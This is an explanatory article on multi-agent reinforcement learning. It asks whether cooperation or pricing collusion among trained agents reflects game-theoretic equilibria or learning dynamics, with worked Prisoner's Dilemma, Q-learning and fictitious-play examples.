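# Whether the behaviour of trained AI agents in groups reflects equilibria or learning dynamics

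## Games, equilibria and agents that learn

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Groups of such agents often settle into lasting patterns, such as sharing a resource, keeping prices high together or fighting. One explanation, from game theory, is that such a pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The rival explanation is that the pattern results from the learning dynamics, the path that strategies follow over time under the agents' update rules. In that case, the pattern depends on how long the agents trained, how much they experimented and which settings the experimenter chose, and it may disappear when any of these changes.

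Equilibrium behaviour and behaviour that is still changing through learning can look the same from outside. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) describes two simple learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In one run, the pair settled into what looked like stable cooperation for about two million rounds and then abandoned it, although neither the game nor the programs had changed. An observer after one million rounds could not have told from the moves alone whether the cooperation would last.

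### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Goll and colleagues used these numbers, and so does *Kant-Q* (2026), which tests an algorithm designed to learn cooperative strategies.

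A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best response in both cases.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. If u(s, t) is what a player earns by playing s while everyone else plays t, then u(s′, t) ≤ u(s, t) must hold for every player and every alternative s′. In this table, only mutual defection meets this condition. Mutual cooperation fails because either player could go from 3 to 5 by switching alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody because the definition considers only switches by a single player. Here, each player earns 1 in equilibrium, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

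Players may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is always at least 1.

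Learning tends to behave differently in zero-sum games and potential games. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a potential game, each outcome can be assigned a single number so that when one player alone switches action, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game, with values of 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when only one player defects and 3 when both do.

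### Playing it again

Everything so far concerns the stage game, which is one round of play. The repeated game has many rounds, and a strategy is a rule that can depend on what happened in earlier ones. This changes which behaviour can be an equilibrium.

How much it changes depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. A reward one round ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two rounds ahead by γ², and so on. Goll and colleagues mention that γ is commonly read as the agent's belief about the probability that the game continues for another round. The open end is important because if both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

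Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Continuing to cooperate yields 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now yields 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more. The threat of punishment then makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, although it cannot be an equilibrium of the stage game.

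The players need some memory for this. With a memory of one round, three symmetric equilibria are possible, according to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026). In the first, both players always defect. In the second, they cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated. In the third, called "win-stay, lose-shift", they cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice and defect otherwise. Which of these equilibria exist depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the amount of random experimentation. Results known as folk theorems show that the number of equilibria grows enormously with longer memories. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that equilibrium analysis alone is not enough to predict which one a population will reach.

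The two learners in the opening example had no memory. Each faced the same opponent every round, with a discount factor of 0.8, but could not base its action on what the opponent had just done. Neither could punish in the sense above, so the threat of punishment cannot have sustained their cooperation.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner typically starts without knowing the payoff table. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule for choosing actions. This rule is called its policy, the machine-learning word for a strategy.

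In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. An agent without memory needs two entries in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one per action. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes one correction:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

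Here max Q is the larger of the two entries. The term in brackets is the new evidence (the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing) minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate in one step.

For example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent's entries might be 10 for cooperating and 8 for defecting. If both agents cooperate, the reward is 3 and the new evidence is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. The gap is 2, so the entry for cooperating rises to 10.2. If the agent cooperates and the other defects, the reward is 0, the new evidence is 9, and the entry for cooperating falls to 9.9. The entry for defecting stays at 8 in both cases because Q-learning updates only the entry for the action taken. If the agent seldom tries an action, its estimate for that action can become badly out of date.

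An agent that remembers the last round keeps a pair of entries for each of that round's four possible outcomes, eight entries in all. The correction works as before, except that max Q is now taken over the pair for the outcome of the round just played.

Agents therefore need to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn their value. The simplest scheme picks a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. Goll and colleagues used a smoother scheme, the Boltzmann policy, in which an action's probability rises with its Q-value and a "temperature" sets how sharply. At temperature 1, Q-values of 10 for cooperation and 8 for defection give cooperation a probability of about 0.88, so the agent would still defect in roughly one round in eight.

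*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) presents policy-gradient methods as the other main family alongside Q-learning. These methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, that outputs a probability for each action. The agent samples an action, observes the reward, and changes the parameters to make that action more probable, with a larger change for a larger reward. High-reward actions gain probability at the expense of low-reward ones. Averaged over many samples, these changes move the parameters in a direction that increases expected reward.

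The learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor are hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter chooses before the run. In a single-agent problem they mostly affect how quickly and reliably the agent finds a solution, but with several learners they can also change which behaviour the agents settle on. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* reports that in a population of gradient learners, differences in learning rate between individuals could determine whether the population ended in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation.

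Chance also affects what agents learn. A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws, including the starting Q-values (if they are random) and the timing of exploratory moves. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with different results, so experimenters repeat a run with several seeds. *Kant-Q* uses five, and counts the target strategy as learned only if every agent ends up with it under every seed. Most such experiments also rely on self-play, which pairs agents that trained together or are copies of one another. Self-play is simple and easy to run, but it means that each agent has only met partners with the same training history.

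### Several learners at once

The easiest way to train a group of agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm. Each agent is then an independent learner, which updates from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Goll and colleagues attribute the popularity of independent learning to its adaptability and to how well it scales as agents are added.

The convergence guarantee for Q-learning with one agent does not generally carry over to many agents. For a lone agent facing finitely many situations and actions, Q-learning's estimates are proven to converge to the correct values. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the same action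 in the same situation always has the same odds of leading to each result.

A second learner breaks the last condition. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, the average immediate reward is 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting. These rewards are 2.7 and 4.6 while the other agent cooperates nine times in ten, but drop to 0.3 and 1.4 if it later learns to cooperate one time in ten. The payoff table stays the same, but the agent's effective environment changes, which is called nonstationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can shift even when its own policy stays fixed.

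The same four numbers show how the shift can mislead an agent. If it last estimated the value of cooperating in the friendly period, at 2.7, and the value of defecting in the hostile one, at 1.4, it will rank cooperation higher, even though defection had the higher payoff in both periods. It will keep comparing estimates from different periods until it has defected often enough to update the old one.

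*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states that Q-learning consequently loses its guarantee of reaching an optimal policy. Agents may still learn well without that guarantee. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but adds that they sometimes perform satisfactorily in practice. Du and colleagues relay an argument that nonstationarity can help, because a growing population of changing opponents may push agents to explore strategies they would otherwise never have found. Without the guarantee, however, long training and stable behaviour are not enough to infer that each agent has found a best response to the others.

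### What hangs on the answer

Economists who study pricing algorithms have debated this question more than most, because regulators want to know whether two programs that keep prices high are colluding. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) separates genuine from spurious collusion, and notes that learning algorithms sometimes reach prices above the competitive level even in markets where collusion cannot be an equilibrium. The same distinction applies to cooperation in general, which is genuine if agents keep it up because defection would be punished, and spurious if it persists because they have failed to learn that defection pays. The two kinds should behave differently when someone disturbs the agents or lets them run for longer.

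One way to test whether cooperation is an equilibrium is to keep training the agents. If each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's, more training under the same conditions does not systematically push either away from cooperation. If they cooperate because their estimates are outdated, each exploratory defection corrects those estimates a little, and the corrections accumulate. The test is imperfect, because learners that never stop exploring can also drift out of a real equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer kept both exploration and learning rates constant, and found that play kept moving from one pair of strategies to another. They therefore measured the share of time that agents spend cooperating, and predicted it from how well each equilibrium withstands the noise of continued learning. Both explanations apply in their model, because the game determines the equilibria and the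 learning dynamics determine how long the agents stay in each.

Changing the payoffs separates the explanations more clearly. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a payoff of 1 for mutual defection, a player who defects against a punishing partner gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, a discounted loss of 3. Raising that payoff to 2, with the others unchanged, cuts the loss to 1 per round, or 1.5 in total, which is less than the gain. No punishment in this game can be harsher, so cooperation that depends on punishment should break down as the agents keep learning. Agents that cooperate because they rarely try defecting would rarely receive the changed payoff, and might keep cooperating for a long time.

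Cooperators also differ in how they fare against a new partner that always defects. A player who cooperates until betrayed loses one round and then defects. A memoryless agent that cooperates because its estimates are outdated gets 0 in most rounds until those estimates adjust. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with strangers as a separate open problem, because an agent has to reciprocate with like-minded partners and still resist exploitation by others. Being part of an equilibrium does not give a strategy this ability, since a best response to one partner can be a poor response to another. Two win-stay, lose-shift players can sustain cooperation with each other, but against a constant defector the same strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5 a round, half of what it would get by always defecting.

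## Stating which equilibrium the behaviour is supposed to reflect

The same run of cooperative moves can be an equilibrium under one description of the agents' situation and not under another. Anyone who claims that two agents are in equilibrium therefore has to specify the game. They also have to specify the kind of equilibrium, because some kinds are much easier to satisfy than others.

### Writing down the game

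The equilibrium depends on the rewards the algorithms actually receive. The Prisoner's Dilemma table applies when each agent learns from its own payoff. If the experimenter trains both agents on the sum of the two payoffs, each receives 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then each agent's best response whatever the other does.

The equilibrium also depends on the game's horizon and on whether the agents can use the round number. If both players know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation, however long the game. But a policy that does not take the round number as an input cannot single out the last round. Two such policies can sustain cooperation through punishment in a game of fixed length, provided it has at least four rounds.

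Agents without memory cannot punish a partner for past behaviour, and memory is of little use to an agent that never meets the same partner again. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, treat the equilibrium of the repeated game as the natural benchmark for a fixed pair that meets every period. They point out that in a large population with anonymous random matching, a player who considers only the current round does almost as well as possible, so the equilibrium of the stage game is the better benchmark.

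It also matters which agents are learning. If one agent's policy is frozen, the other faces a single-agent problem with a definite best response. If both keep learning, each agent's current moves also affect its partner's later behaviour, so the learning rules are part of the game.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, these details change the verdict as follows.

| The agents' game | Can lasting mutual cooperation be a Nash equilibrium outcome? |
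|---|---|
| One round | No |
| One round, each agent rewarded with the summed payoffs | Yes, and it is the only one |
| Many rounds, no memory | No |
| Many rounds, both can act on knowing the last | No |
| Open-ended, one round of memory, discount factor 0.4 | No |
| Open-ended, one round of memory, discount factor 0.6 | Yes, but so can mutual defection |

### Patience, punishment and the folk theorem

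The threshold between the last two rows is the discount factor of 0.5 worked out earlier for players who cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and P the payoff for mutual defection. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger sustains cooperation when

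γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so no strategy can sustain constant cooperation when the discount factor γ is below 0.5. Milder punishments require a higher discount factor. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection, so a defector gains T − R once and loses only γ(R − P) in the next round. With these payoffs, the gain is 2 and the loss is 2γ, so the pair is not in equilibrium at any discount factor below 1.

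*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies two pricing algorithms that each choose between a competitive and a monopoly price. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to undercut is small, so grim trigger needs a discount factor of only about 0.21, and win-stay, lose-shift about 0.27. The paper also derives how a partner's exploration changes these limits. If the partner picks a random action with probability 0.1, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the one-round-memory version of grim trigger can be an equilibrium only for discount factors between about 0.57 and 0.97. There is an upper limit because a very patient player would rather keep cooperating after a breakdown, in the hope that a random move by the partner restarts cooperation.

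Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, because cooperating with a partner who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change what the partner does later.

The folk theorem generalises the argument. Suppose some pattern of play gives each player a higher average payoff than they could guarantee themselves alone. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those same average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed amount is 1, so many patterns qualify, including some that nobody would call cooperative. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty for any departure. The first player then averages 2 and the second about 3.7. Saying that behaviour is consistent with equilibrium in a repeated game therefore means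 very little unless one also names the strategies and shows that the agents follow them.

### Kinds of equilibrium beyond Nash

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves never produce. This stricter definition excludes empty threats. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect when γ is at least 0.5, since mutual defection is itself an equilibrium once it has begun. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is a Nash equilibrium at γ = 0.9 when both players use it, but it is not subgame-perfect. If one player defects once, the other's retaliation starts an alternation that gives the retaliator 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3. Forgiving the defection would give 3 in every round, worth 30, so the wronged player would do better not to carry out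 the threat.

This matters for trained agents because they may have little experience of the histories in which they would have to punish. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found no evidence of credible threats between pairs of pretrained pricing policies. Self-confirming equilibrium, a weaker notion that Fudenberg and Levine mention, fits such agents better. It requires players to know well what happens along the path they follow, but not what would happen off it. Two agents that cooperate because each wrongly expects the other to punish defection can be in such an equilibrium, as long as neither tries defecting.

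Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, define an approximate equilibrium as one in which no player can gain more than a stated tolerance by changing strategy alone. Whether behaviour counts as an equilibrium can therefore depend on the size of the tolerance. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of neural-network pricing algorithms and found that in 36% of cases the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so a slightly larger tolerance would count those pairs as being in equilibrium.

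With a loose enough tolerance, cooperation can be an approximate equilibrium even in a game with a known end. If two grim-trigger players meet for exactly 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. Cooperating throughout is therefore an approximate equilibrium if the tolerance is 0.02 per round. A paper that claims an approximate equilibrium should state the tolerance and whether it applies to the total or the average payoff.

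Quantal-response equilibrium allows for noisy choice. Each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and each correctly anticipates the other's noise. In the usual version the probabilities follow the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann policy, which Wang and Wu call a smooth best response. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, defecting in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1 + q more, so at temperature σ the symmetric equilibrium solves

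q = 1/(1 + exp((1 + q)/σ))

The equilibrium probability of cooperation is about 0.23 at temperature 1 and below 0.02 at temperature 0.25. It stays below one half at any temperature because defection always has the higher payoff. Noisy equilibrium play may therefore explain some cooperation in a memoryless pair, but it cannot explain cooperation in most rounds.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than Nash in another way. It is a joint distribution over everyone's actions that allows the players' choices to be correlated. It requires only that no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others' behaviour stayed the same. Suppose that two players of Rock-Paper-Scissors never tie, and that each of the six decisive outcomes occurs a sixth of the time. Both players average zero, and either would still average zero by always playing any one action,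 so the condition holds. Yet a player about to choose Rock could infer that the opponent will play Paper or Scissors, and would do better on average by switching to Scissors.

*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) notes that algorithms with no external regret (those that do as well in the long run as the best fixed action in hindsight) converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating.

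### Equilibrium between learning algorithms

So far the players have chosen strategies. We can also ask whether their learning algorithms are best responses to each other. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives an example of how the answer for algorithms can differ from the answer for strategies. The row player's payoff comes first.

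| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and Left is the best response to Down. Two learners that settle on Down and Left have found the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and the row player earns 2. But a row player that always plays Up will lead an adaptive partner to play Right, and will earn 3. The row player therefore gains by replacing its learning algorithm, so the two algorithms are not in equilibrium even though the actions they learned are.

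Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, define a pair of algorithms as a learning equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average reward by using another algorithm, whatever the payoff table is. The efficient version adds a time limit. The players must earn nearly what a Nash equilibrium would give them, and deviating must no longer raise a player's average reward, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required.

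They proved that such a pair exists whenever players can see each other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm tries every combination of actions once, which takes four rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It then computes an equilibrium and plays it, and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. When players cannot see each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium does not always exist. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) also requires the algorithms to remain in equilibrium after the players have made mistakes for a while, a condition similar to subgame perfection.

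Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, which their designers play when they choose algorithms. Economists writing about pricing software call the learning game a meta-game. Den Boer and colleagues argue that it is the relevant game for firms, because competitors don't have to use the same Q-learning program.

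They tested this by pairing Q-learning with Exp3. Exp3 is a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards prices that have earned well, and it has a proven limit on its regret against any opponent. The table gives the row firm's discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999, scaled so that 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
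|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whether its rival uses Exp3 or Q-learning, but both firms earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. The choice of algorithm is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual Q-learning is not an equilibrium of it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the differences almost vanish because the firms care only about the early rounds, when Q-learning is still setting prices nearly at random. The positive numbers do not measure collusion, since most of the prices that den Boer and colleagues allowed were above the competitive level.

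Luo and colleagues reach a less reassuring result with a different set of strategies. Their players choose a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it during play. When the firms had equal costs, each family of algorithms they tried (Q-learning, a bandit method called UCB, and language models) had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion. With unequal costs, rational choice of strategy substantially reduced collusion. The two studies do not contradict each other, because den Boer and colleagues let a firm abandon Q-learning for a rival method and start from scratch, while Luo and colleagues start from pretrained policies. Whether a claim about the meta-game holds therefore depends on which alternatives the players are given.

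Whether the learning game matters depends on who controls the agents. Competing firms can each replace their software, but when one experimenter trains both agents in a laboratory, neither agent can change its algorithm. The pair can therefore keep cooperating for as long as the experiment runs, even if a different algorithm would exploit their cooperation.

### The dispute over equilibrium as a yardstick

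Shoham and colleagues wrote their article because they thought researchers were using equilibrium without asking what it was for. They found five aims in the literature, often mixed together. Some researchers use learning rules to compute equilibria, and some try to describe how people or animals learn. Others ask which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, design controllers for a team, or look for an agent that earns a high reward against a given class of opponents. A proof that a rule converges to a Nash equilibrium serves the first aim, but it is not evidence that any real population behaves that way.

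They also doubted that equilibrium predicts much in complicated games, where no player can survey all the strategies. Their example was the Rock-Paper-Scissors world championship, whose winners try to predict their opponents' moves instead of randomising evenly. But they wrote that equilibria become more instructive as the stage game gets simpler and the repetition gets longer.

Fudenberg and Levine, replying as game theorists, shared the worry about a rush to equilibrium but thought the tournament a poor example, because someone who wins after the fact need not have played an equilibrium strategy. They thought it better to ask whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium. They also had reservations about learning equilibrium. Economists want to know when and why play comes to look like an equilibrium, and assuming that the learning rules already form one "begs the question".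 Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected from the AI side that game theory cannot usefully frame the whole field.

Fudenberg and Levine wrote that equilibrium play is very hard to identify outside the laboratory. If prices move, the firms may be out of equilibrium, their costs may have changed, or they may be following a repeated-game equilibrium in which prices move. People who train artificial agents have less excuse for leaving open which explanation applies, because they set the payoffs themselves and can usually inspect the policies and rerun the experiment.

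### Four readings of the same behaviour

Suppose two agents have cooperated for a hundred thousand rounds. Cooperation may be the only equilibrium of their game, as it is when both learn from the summed payoffs. In that case, the game alone is enough to predict the outcome, and any learning process that ends in equilibrium must end in cooperation.

Cooperation may also be one of several equilibria, as with patient agents that remember the last round. The payoffs then explain why neither agent gains by abandoning cooperation, but not why the pair came to cooperate when mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

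Behaviour can also last without being an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of their two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95. About 41% ended with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift, and another 6% in grim trigger or permanent defection. The remaining 53% or so settled on pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium. In an example they constructed of such a pair, both players cooperate in every round, but one would keep cooperating even if betrayed, so the other could earn more each round by always defecting. Exploration had fallen almost to zero by the end of the simulations, so the firms had little chance of discovering such opportunities.

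The cooperation may instead be a metastable phase, a period in which behaviour looks settled but eventually breaks down without any outside change. The clearest case is the memoryless pair that cooperated for two million rounds and then stopped. Either this or lasting non-equilibrium behaviour can result when agents could gain by defecting but haven't noticed. Which one occurs may depend on whether they keep exploring long enough to find that opportunity.

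Asking whether behaviour reflects equilibrium or dynamics is therefore too simple when a game has several equilibria, because something has to select among them. Wang and Wu show a learning rule that does this. Each player in their model holds a belief about the others' policies, plays a smooth best response to it and occasionally tests it against what the others did. A player replaces a belief that fails the test, and replaces one that passes with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the value the player expects and f is an increasing function that the designer picks. With ξ = 0.01, a player whose f(V) is 1 replaces a belief that passed once in a hundred times on average, and a player whose f(V) is 3 does so once in a million.

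Dissatisfied players therefore upset the current arrangement far more often than satisfied ones. Wang and Wu prove that, as exploration and testing errors become rare, the players spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest f(V) in the group as high as possible. When firms use the rule to choose repeatedly how much to produce, every firm ends up earning more than it would in the one-round equilibrium, given enough patience, memory and accurate observation.

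Both explanations are true of those firms. Their collusion is an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, and they reached that equilibrium rather than another because of how they explore. A designer could steer the group towards an equilibrium that favours one firm by giving that firm a different f, without changing the payoffs.

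## What to expect from fictitious play

Fictitious play is a learning rule in which each player chooses the best response to how often the others have played each action so far. George W. Brown proposed it around 1950 to compute equilibria. Researchers later adapted it to games with many successive moves. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) note in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that this version became part of the AI system that reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft, a strategy video game.

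Each player keeps a tally of how often the other has chosen each action. The tally may start above zero to represent an initial belief. Before every round, the player divides each count by the total, treats the resulting frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next move, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This is also the action that would have earned the most in total against the moves in the tally.

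Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, point out that a player would reason this way if it believed that its opponent draws every move from one fixed but unknown mixed strategy. When both players use the rule, both beliefs are wrong, because each player's behaviour depends on what the other did. The tally also omits the order of moves, so a player cannot notice that defection provokes retaliation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players using the rule therefore defect from the first round, whatever they initially believe. Applied to single moves, the rule can lead to equilibria of the stage game but not to cooperation that depends on punishment. Fudenberg and Kreps call it "a fairly unsavory combination" for the same players to meet repeatedly yet consider only the current round. They find this short-sightedness more natural in the large, randomly matched populations discussed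 earlier.

### Matching pennies by hand

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time. In the table, each player starts with half a count for heads to prevent ties. The tallies list heads first.

| Round | Matcher's tally of the mismatcher | Mismatcher's tally of the matcher | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Share of heads so far (matcher, mismatcher) |
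|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | Heads | Tails | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 0 | Tails | Tails | 0.50, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.5, 2 | 1.5, 1 | Tails | Tails | 0.33, 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5, 3 | 1.5, 2 | Tails | Heads | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 3 | Tails | Heads | 0.20, 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.5, 3 | 1.5, 4 | Tails | Heads | 0.17, 0.50 |
| 7 | 3.5, 3 | 1.5, 5 | Heads | Heads | 0.29, 0.57 |
| 8 | 4.5, 3 | 2.5, 5 | Heads | Heads | 0.38, 0.63 |
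| 9 | 5.5, 3 | 3.5, 5 | Heads | Heads | 0.44, 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.5, 3 | 4.5, 5 | Heads | Heads | 0.50, 0.70 |
| 11 | 7.5, 3 | 5.5, 5 | Heads | Tails | 0.55, 0.64 |

The players keep the first pair of moves for one round, the next pair for two, the next for three, and so on. By round 1,000 they are in a run of 45 identical rounds. Each player's share of heads still approaches one half, because each run becomes small compared with the whole history.

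### Where the averages converge

If the average frequencies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some player would eventually see that an action it regularly played was doing worse than another, and would stop playing it. It is harder to show that the frequencies converge.

*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game. In the proof, Robinson tracks the total each action would have earned against the other player's past moves. Distance from equilibrium can be measured by the gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain per round by switching alone to a best response against the other's average play. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium.

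The proof assumes that the result holds for every smaller game made by deleting rows or columns, and divides the history of play into long windows. If some action is never a best response during a window, the players move as they would in the smaller game without it, so the total gap (the gap per round times the number of rounds) grows only slightly. If every action is a best response at some point in the window, the totals for each player's actions must be close together at the end, because no total can change by more than a fixed amount per round. This limits the total gap, however long the earlier history was. The total gap therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the gap per round shrinks to zero.

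Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single number, the potential, rises whenever a player gains by switching actions alone. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) gives a short proof for the version Brown first described, in which the players update in turn. When a player switches actions, only the other player's latest move has changed the comparison between the old action and the new one, so the new action must do better against that move. Apart from ties, every switch therefore raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

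The argument fails when both players update at once. Two players who want to match but start out mismatched may both switch and remain mismatched. But Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that the averages still converge in potential games under simultaneous updating. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) starts from this result.

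Fictitious play is simpler in games solvable by dominance. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does, and a game is solvable by dominance if repeatedly deleting such actions leaves one outcome. Fictitious players stop using the deleted actions after a finite time. In the earlier game where Down always gives the row player a higher payoff than Up, the row player chooses Down in every round. A column player that starts with a tally of ten for Up and none for Down plays Right at first, but switches permanently to Left once it has seen more than twenty Downs.

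Even in a zero-sum game, the averages can approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives this example, with the row player's payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, the column player always chooses column 3, and the row player may choose row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the column player stays with column 3, both rows earn the same, so whichever row was better before stays better, and the row player keeps repeating it. The share of rounds in which the row player has chosen row 1 therefore moves across the whole range until column 3 stops being the best response. Moving that share from 1/4 to 3/4 takes twice as many rounds as were played before the move began. An observer can therefore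 see the row player repeat one action for most of an experiment and then change, although both players' averages are close to equilibrium throughout.

### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which the averages do not converge. The row player earns 1 by choosing the same number as the column player. The column player earns 1 by choosing the number just below the row player's, or 3 if the row player chooses 1.

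| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1. The column player's evidence increasingly favours column 3, so it moves there. The row player follows to row 3, the column player moves to column 2, and play passes through six outcomes in all before returning to the start.

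Play also cycles in matching pennies, but there each run is only one round longer than the last. In Shapley's game each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. Each run makes up about a third of the history when it ends, so the frequency of each action never stops swinging between about 13% and 59%.

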